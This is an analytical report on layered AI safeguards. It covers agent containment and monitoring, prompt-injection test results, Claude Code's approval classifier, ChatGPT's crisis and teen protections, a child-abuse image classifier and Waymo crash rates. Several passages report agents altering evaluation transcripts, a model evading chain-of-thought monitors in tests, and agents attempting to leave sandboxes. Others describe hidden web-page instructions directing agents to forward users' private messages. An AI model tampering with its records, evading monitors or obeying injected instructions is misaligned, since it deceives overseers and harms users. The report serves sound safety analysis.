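In July, a single decision to test the models with reduced safeguards removed several layers at once. Anthropic's contractor platforms had a similar common-cause failure when a single setting switched off both blocking and logging. OpenAI's new rules make such failures less likely, but the strictest requirements depend on the model and the type of work. If staff underestimated a model's abilities or mislabelled a workload, they could give the model a weaker sandbox and less monitoring at the same time.

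Monitoring can also fail because isolation has failed. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, so the record did not match what the agent had done. The alterations they saw were all small. Still, an investigator that relies on a transcript is only as reliable as the system that protects the transcript. Detectors that read the model's internal activity do not have this weakness, so there is good reason to keep them as a separate source of alerts and not just as a low-compute first stage.

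Another weakness of chain-of-thought monitoring is that if a model's written reasoning stops revealing what it is doing, every investigator that depends on that reasoning gets worse at the same time. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI's tests showed a measurable decline in how easily monitors could follow this model's reasoning. OpenAI says the finding comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The decline therefore doesn't show that Astra hides its reasoning in normal use, but it suggests that this layer would be weakest when a model is trying to evade it, which is when OpenAI needs it most. OpenAI also wants monitoring methods that use more than the chain of thought.

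OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This may be unavoidable, because people cannot read thousands of long transcripts in time. Wijk and colleagues also had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. But if related models write the code, attack the sandbox in tests and investigate the alerts, they may all overlook the same flaw. The errors that models share on forecasts and exams give some reason to expect this, though nobody has published a measurement for OpenAI's system.

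The people who receive the alerts are a more independent layer, but false alarms can weaken it. Most alerts could be false, as with any detector of rare events. A team that has paused valuable work for several false alarms may dismiss the next one more quickly or ask for a less sensitive detector.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This supports OpenAI's decision to spend on alignment as well as sandboxes, because a model that stops when a task is impossible never tries to get out of the sandbox, even if the sandbox has flaws. But alignment training also fails sometimes, and the July agents had been through training too.

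### Hidden instructions in web pages

An agent that shops or answers email for someone is more likely to be misled by what it reads than to attack its developer's network. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that the agent will process. A web page might contain invisible text telling the agent to forward its user's private messages. The agent has to read the page to do its job, and the model receives both the attacker's words and the user's as text.

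Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain malicious instructions and rewards it for identifying and refusing them. Classifiers then scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context window. This second layer has not always added much protection. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards, and 1.4% with the improved ones.

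Results for the next generations of models depend heavily on the attacker. When attackers could adapt to the model's responses, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, before safeguards were applied, according to VentureBeat. About two months before Opus 5.5 came out, the published browser figure fell to zero with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. Even if future attacks resemble those tested, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

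Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test included. Without production safeguards, however, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A model that better resists third parties' instructions may not be better at refusing a user's own harmful requests, so developers have to test the two separately.

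Comparisons between companies are harder. OpenAI published a single robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks in one setting, which cannot be set against Anthropic's rates for adaptive attackers. One direct comparison does exist, although Anthropic commissioned it. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding agents with access to a browser. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results, with and without an automatic check on each action:

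| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

The check stopped about 69% of the attacks that would have worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost no attacks worked on the Claude models even without the check, so the test provides very little evidence of how much it helps them. The attacks were designed against an older Claude model and were new to every model in the test. Trajectory Labs did not test the safeguards in either company's own browser products, and OpenAI updated its checking system afterwards. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

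### A small risk over many attempts

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

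Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The likely reason is that targets vary in difficulty, as inputs did for the separately written programs, so an attacker who has failed 50 times has probably picked a hard one. This is less reassuring when attackers can choose their targets, because they can abandon the hard ones.

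Safeguards also become less effective when attackers can try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of only about a quarter. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without extra safeguards. Limiting what an agent can do and read may therefore protect users better than adding another filter, but it also makes the agent less useful.

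The risk looks different to a user and to the company that runs the service. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains a hidden attack, each attack works 1% of the time, and an agent reads 100 pages a day. The agent would read three or four hostile pages a year, and its user would have about a 3.6% chance of being a victim. Many people might accept that risk for a useful assistant, especially if the agent can't spend much money. A company with a million such users should expect about 36,500 successful attacks a year. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why Anthropic calls a 1% success rate "meaningful risk". OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, so companies also have to limit what a successful attack can do.

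### Approval prompts

One way to limit the damage an agent can do is to have it ask for approval before it does anything risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who see many of these prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. A sandbox is a safe alternative, but someone has to configure it for each new ability, and an agent that never asks is unsafe in most situations.

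Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they review occasional large decisions more carefully than frequent small ones. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

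Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

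The published counts also show how much the two layers overlap, which is rare for AI safeguards:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. If a command had needed approval from both the classifier and the tester, 110 would still have gone through. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The two layers' failures were therefore not independent, even though one layer was a person and the other a machine. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

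The testers were not working on their own projects, so the study may underestimate how carefully people protect their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. However, users chose their own settings and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

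In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code. The classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. Once, when someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, the classifier stopped Claude from granting full administrative control. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The most doubtful sessions therefore rely on manual approval, which did worse in the study, although people may read approval prompts more carefully if they see them rarely.

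With the change, users get fewer interruptions and no longer pay for the classifier's computing, but some risk remains. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Those attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so the miss rate in ordinary use is unknown.

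Anthropic's acceptance criterion was that auto mode be at least as safe as an average user clicking through approval prompts. The classifier easily meets it, mainly because the average user catches so little. A miss rate of 11% on clearly dangerous commands may be tolerable for a hobby project with a backup, but it would be far too high for a hospital's live database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

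## ChatGPT: safeguards for teenagers and users in distress

ChatGPT's users vary far more than Claude Code's in what can harm them. They include 14-year-olds learning algebra, novelists writing violent scenes and people thinking about suicide. OpenAI originally specified one ideal behaviour for all of them, then added protections for minors as the service grew.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) mentions seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. The claims in these lawsuits are allegations and do not establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's death.

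That same month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its layered safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, then many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was.

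### Why long conversations weaken a safeguard

Part of the problem is that small risks add up over many replies, as they do over many prompt injections. If a model independently mishandled one reply in 1,000, a conversation with 300 replies would have a 26% chance of containing a bad one. OpenAI's admission implies that the failure rate can also rise as the conversation goes on, which is worse. If it rose steadily from one in 1,000 to one in 100 over those 300 replies, the chance would be about 81%. These rates are invented, but they show why testing single replies is a poor way to judge the safety of a companion that someone talks to every night.

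OpenAI did not explain why the training degrades. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. As the conversation grows, a statement of distress becomes a smaller part of it, and the model may continue the tone of its earlier replies even after that tone has become dangerous.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A classifier that judges each reply separately would miss this too. A long conversation could therefore weaken both the model's training and the filter behind it, which would be a common-cause failure without any attacker involved.

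OpenAI has worked on both problems. In October 2025 it reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations. In May 2026 it announced further training and a new layer called safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

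In OpenAI's tests, the May changes increased safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, were 39% and 52%. OpenAI gave no starting rates for these gains. A safe-response rate that is already 95% can't rise by 50%, so the May tests were probably harder than the October ones. The results are good evidence of improvement but don't show how often ChatGPT still fails.

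The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain errors. An error could make ChatGPT treat someone who had been asking about a friend as suicidal. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. The privacy risk is harder to test, because even a short-lived note about suicidal thoughts is very sensitive information.

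### A small share of 1.2 billion people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what percentage of users show signs of crisis in a given week. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The last column applies the 2025 percentages to that number, assuming they have not changed.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
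|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The rows can't be added together because one person can show several signs. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since any service with this many users will have many who are ill or desperate.

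OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the estimates significantly. Suppose only 0.05% of users were at risk, and a detector caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged about 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.15% of users, three times the true share. People who hide their intentions would make the estimate lower. The estimates are best read as orders of magnitude.

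Even so, these figures show how a high success rate can leave a lot of harm. If ChatGPT responded well to 99% of the 1.8 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, 18,000 would get a poor response.

ChatGPT's actual failure rate is unknown. OpenAI estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% for self-harm and about 80% for emotional reliance. On more than 1,000 difficult self-harm conversations, an automated grader scored 91% of the updated model's replies as compliant, up from 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the remaining 9% does not measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

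Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies agreed on what counts as a failure only 71% to 77% of the time. They still found 52% fewer undesired replies about self-harm from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. All of these tests measure ChatGPT's replies and don't track what happens to the people who read them.

OpenAI compares each model with its predecessor, which shows whether the product is getting safer but doesn't set a limit on how many poor responses are acceptable. The people most at risk have no say in how many are acceptable, except perhaps later, through the courts.

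### The layers for people in crisis

OpenAI had several protections before the lawsuits, including trained refusals, referrals to crisis lines and classifiers that could block a reply. It then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would add parental controls and send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By October 2025 it was sending sensitive conversations that began with other models to safer ones. OpenAI reported the effect of that month's model update but did not report separately how much the routing contributed.

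| Safeguard | Whom it covers | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive replies and crisis lines | Everyone | The model recognises distress |
| Classifiers that block replies | Everyone, more strictly for minors and logged-out users | The classifier judges the severity correctly |
| Routing to a safer model | People in sensitive conversations | The system recognises the conversation as sensitive |
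| Safety summaries | People whose earlier conversations raised serious concerns | The system noticed those concerns and recorded them accurately |
| Alerts to a trusted contact | Users who have nominated an adult | The system detects danger and a reviewer agrees |
| Alerts to parents | Teenagers with linked accounts | A parent has set up the link and the system detects danger |

These six layers all depend on software recognising distress from what someone types. If a person doesn't mention their distress openly, or jokes about it, all of them may stay inactive. One detection method may catch what another misses, but OpenAI has published no figures on how much they overlap. Break reminders in long sessions depend only on the length of the session, but they are among the weakest safeguards because the user can ignore them.

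Human review is more independent, but it comes after automatic detection and can't cover everyone. Spending five minutes a week on each of 1.8 million people would require 3,750 full-time reviewers. OpenAI therefore uses human reviewers for only a small number of cases. In August 2025 it described a team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to hurt someone else. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI might refer imminent threats of serious violence to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police because it considered these conversations too private.

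OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a less intrusive option. A user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff review the case before any message goes out. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour, and the message contains no transcripts.

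Although an hour is quick for a human review, it is slow for someone in immediate danger, so the alert can't replace a crisis line. It also helps only people who had someone to nominate and did so in advance, which probably excludes many of the most isolated users. But it has an advantage over police referral, because people may speak less openly if they fear a police visit.

### Guessing who is a child

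OpenAI can give teenagers stronger protection only if it knows which users are teenagers, and a child can enter a false date of birth. In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals, which include the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. The current rules in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also include the general topics that users talk about. A prediction can override the date of birth a user gave and can change later.

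Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users who say they are under 18, or appear to be, in a separate version of ChatGPT, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). This version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, dangerous challenges and content that encourages unhealthy dieting. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and change some settings. They may also receive alerts about serious distress, which now cover eating disorders, but they can't read the conversations.

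An adult wrongly placed in the teen version loses some functions and has to give up some privacy to get them back. Persona, an outside company, checks a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. A child wrongly placed in the adult version loses the extra protections, although ChatGPT should still refuse to give anyone instructions for self-harm.

Suppose *q* is the probability that an account belongs to a child, *C* the harm of treating a child as an adult, and *A* the harm of treating an adult as a child. Using the teen version does less expected harm when

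*q × C > (1 − q) × A*, or equivalently *q > A / (A + C)*

If treating a child as an adult is nine times as harmful as treating an adult as a child, the system should choose the teen version whenever *q* is above 10%. Nine in ten of the accounts just above that threshold would belong to adults. An easier age check lets adults undo the mistake sooner, which reduces *A* and justifies a lower threshold. If *A* fell by half, the threshold would drop to about 5%.

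When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or lacks information, it defaults to the safer teen version of ChatGPT, a safety margin like the one around Fable 5's cyber filters. It has not published how confident it must be to treat someone as an adult, or how often its age predictions are wrong. If, for example, 100,000 of a million accounts belonged to teenagers, a system that recognised 90% of the teenagers and misjudged 5% of the adults would leave 10,000 teenagers in the adult version. It would also put 45,000 adults in the teen version, where they would make up a third of the users.

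OpenAI will hear more often about adults wrongly treated as teenagers than about teenagers who get the adult version. The adults get a notice and have a reason to complain, but a 15-year-old with the adult version may be pleased with it, and the parents may never find out. If OpenAI adjusted the system mainly in response to complaints, more children would gradually get the adult version. OpenAI therefore needs to test the system on accounts whose owners' ages it has established in some other way.

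A mistake in the age check can also become permanent, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has verified the user. This spares adults from repeated checks, but a teenager whom Persona wrongly passed as an adult would also lose the protection of age prediction.

### Three complaints about age prediction

Privacy advocates object that a company can't pick out children without examining everybody. Age prediction infers age from the habits of adults who never agreed to share it, and verifying with a selfie or ID creates a record that someone could steal. OpenAI answers in *Building towards age prediction* that when its principles conflict, "we prioritize teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom". Persona, the outside company that handles verification, deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. This limits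 the damage from a breach but doesn't resolve the objection. Adults can avoid age prediction by verifying their age, which means showing Persona a face or an ID, or they can email OpenAI to object.

Adults who want fewer restrictions complain about having to prove that they are adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will guess if you’re a teen* compares the system to a bouncer at a club. OpenAI replies that recognising teenagers lets it "treat adults like adults". This is a good argument, because a product that couldn't tell teenagers from adults would have to restrict everyone or protect teenagers less. But it will not satisfy a 40-year-old crime writer whom the system takes for a teenager. Proving one's age is a small burden for someone willing to take a selfie, and a much larger one for someone who has good reason not to send their face or ID to a stranger.

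Child-safety campaigners, by contrast, worry about the children the system misses and the parents who never link an account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards — but Safety Gaps Remain* (2026) describes limits to both parental monitoring and age prediction. OpenAI replies that the main protections are on by default, so they don't depend on an attentive parent. Keeping conversations private from parents also has a benefit, since a teenager may ask for help with something they can't yet discuss at home.

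OpenAI has begun to publish tests of how its models treat users under 18 in conversations about self-harm, eating disorders and other difficult subjects. But these tests only measure how well the protections work once the system has correctly identified a user as a teenager. Without the error rates for age prediction, neither parents nor adults misclassified as teenagers can judge whether OpenAI has set a reasonable threshold for treating a user as under 18.

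### A classifier with published error rates

OpenAI has been more open about a different safeguard for children. On 16 November 2026 it released a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images, and offered it free to vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced it alongside new warnings in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, a document on how a model works and how well it performs. ROOST, which makes free online safety software and helped OpenAI distribute the classifier, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this is the first model card for a classifier of this kind.

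The classifier is one of several layers. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching can't recognise new images, so OpenAI also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. OpenAI sends confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which helped OpenAI train and test the new tool.

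The threshold score at which such a classifier flags an image affects both its recall, the share of abuse images it finds, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A lower threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Missed images leave abused children undiscovered. False flags also cause unusual harms here, because reviewers have to look at more distressing material and an innocent person could face suspicion of a very serious crime.

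Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared the new tool with its existing one on images uploaded by users. OpenAI estimated that the new tool finds about as many abusive images with 48% fewer flags. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200, raising precision from 20% to 38%. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that images flagged by the new tool were about twice as likely to contain abuse. At this setting, reviewers have fewer images to check and fewer users are wrongly flagged. A lower threshold could have found more abuse, but with a smaller reduction in flags.

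Precision in a test can look very different in live traffic, as ROOST emphasises. Abuse images are far rarer in ordinary uploads than in a typical test set, so a larger share of the flags will be wrong. Results from OpenAI's first partners show how hard it is to reduce performance to one number:

- Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video models for other companies, confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.
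- At invideo AI, a video-generation company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, which sells content-moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The first figure concerns precision at a strict threshold, the second depends on a company's ban rules as well as the classifier's accuracy, and the third is recall for one kind of image. An organisation using the classifier would have to measure precision on its own traffic and have enough reviewers to check what gets flagged.

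In ChatGPT, someone who appears to be looking for abuse material now sees a warning that explains the consequences and offers help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. Starting with a short suspension makes a mistaken first flag less damaging.

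The classifier detects abuse of some groups of children less reliably than others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups. It missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. It was also weaker on the youngest children, according to ROOST.

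An average can hide a gap this large. If a tenth of the images were in the group with 61.3% recall and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, overall recall would still be 85%. The classifier could pass an acceptance criterion based on the average but would fail one that required similar protection for every group. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the missed images but produce more false flags. Lowering it only for Black children would require software to guess each child's race, and would probably send more innocent photographs of them to review. Better training data avoids both problems, but it is hard to obtain because possessing the material is a crime in most countries.

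Adding another classifier may not help much if it learned from images similar to those used for the existing one. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes combining a nudity detector with an age estimator, without training on abuse images. The two methods fail in different ways, so together they might find more abuse images than two versions of either one. Someone would still have to check whether the age estimator also performs worse on Black children.

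Hash matching doesn't depend on a child's appearance in the same way, but it could have the same gap, because investigators can add an image to a database of known material only after somebody has found it. If classifiers find fewer images of Black children, fewer of those images will reach the database.

Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the disparity, and say it should investigate the causes and show improvement. Because other developers publish no comparable figures, nobody knows whether their classifiers do better. A customer who avoided OpenAI's tool because of the 61.3% figure might choose one that misses more.

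## Waymo: measured crash rates and a freeway ban

American operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including minor ones that human drivers often don't report. Outsiders can therefore count the harm that gets past the safeguards, which for most AI systems they have to guess. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs a ride-hailing service with nobody at the wheel. It estimates that over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. In November California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

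### Layers in the car and around it

A Waymo car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Glare or darkness can hamper a camera without affecting radar, so the sensors tend to fail in different conditions. Backup computing, braking, steering and power help the car stop safely if a main system breaks. These layers offer less protection when every part works but the driving software misinterprets a scene, because all the sensors feed that software.

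Other layers limit where and how much the cars drive. Waymo approves each version of its software for particular roads, weather and other conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company controls exposure when it approves a release. Waymo can leave out a difficult condition such as denser fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, and give fewer miles to cities where it is less sure of the software. Halving the mileage halves the expected number of crashes, though it doesn't make the car any safer per mile.

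When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote assistance worker. Waymo also monitors the fleet and can suspend some or all service. If these safeguards miss a defect, the company can issue a recall, which for a driverless car often means a software update.

California also requires companies to test in two stages, with a safety driver and then without one, before they can apply for deployment, according to Fredly (2026) in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Each stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles, which is too few to show much about injuries. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an average driver would have an 83% chance of finishing a stage without an injury crash. The rules also create temporary no-go zones around emergencies, according to the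 California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Waymo's acceptance criterion is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from industry standards that American regulators also use. It sets no numerical threshold. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen list the factors it takes into account in US regulation, including the product's usefulness, the severity and likelihood of harm, and how feasible it is to eliminate the risk. Waymo applies the idea through twelve criteria.

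| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
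| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Individual risks that stay above "very low" after fixes |
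| Field safety | New problems in cars already on the road |

Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet add up all the risks of such a complex system numerically, so Waymo's managers weigh the twelve results by judgement. The person responsible for each method reports to a steering committee of senior leaders. The committee makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the software and on what scale. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes them harder to loosen after a disappointing result. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

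Using several tests can reveal a specific weakness, such as poor behaviour around cyclists, that a good average would hide. But outsiders can't check the decision to release. Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, and Waymo's own staff set the targets, run the tests and approve the release. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how a company should show that its cars are ready. The public crash data provide a check after release, and Waymo says they are not the basis for judging a car "safe enough".

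### Building a human driver to compare with

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, where the benchmark rate would give 1,023. The count includes every crash in which anyone was reported injured, regardless of fault.

The benchmark starts from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Researchers exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary a lot within a county. They also raise the injury benchmark, since NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be somewhat smaller, at about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, with no correction for underreporting.

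A mistake in units can distort the comparison more than this. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo's figures are for crashed vehicles, so the benchmark has to be too. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the lower figure would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

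| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The Bay Area accounts for 30% of the miles but about 59% of the avoided crashes because its benchmark is so high. If that benchmark were wrong, the overall figure would change noticeably. The smallest reduction in the table, in Los Angeles, is still 65%.

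An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, a reduction of 68% (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*). CarScoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception in its headline, although Waymo's own injury figures there are better than its average.

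### What critics dispute about the benchmark

Koopman and Widen object that the average human driver is too easy a comparison. That average includes some drunk or distracted drivers and many people in old cars without modern safety equipment. They describe a hypothetical fleet whose lower death rate comes entirely from automatic emergency braking, and whose computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car.

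An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

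Waymo's crash rate is harder to compare with that of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its collision tests but can't calculate a real crash rate for one. The average driver is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo has made a city's roads safer, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver would need the crash rate for careful drivers.

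Another dispute is whether to count crashes that weren't the robotaxi's fault. Koopman and Widen warn that a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly could be hit from behind repeatedly without ever being legally at fault, so they want companies to count every crash, which Waymo does. Its cars were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the benchmark of 169. The reduction was much larger at intersections, where they had 15 crashes against a benchmark of 404. The counts don't show how much of this difference comes from the cars' braking and how much from inattentive drivers behind them.

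### The rule of three

Injury crashes are frequent enough to compare directly, but deaths are so rare that a safe fleet may go a very long way without one. Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting such a record. Suppose *n* independent trials produce no events, and each trial has the same probability *p* of producing one. The chance of a clean record is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

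*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

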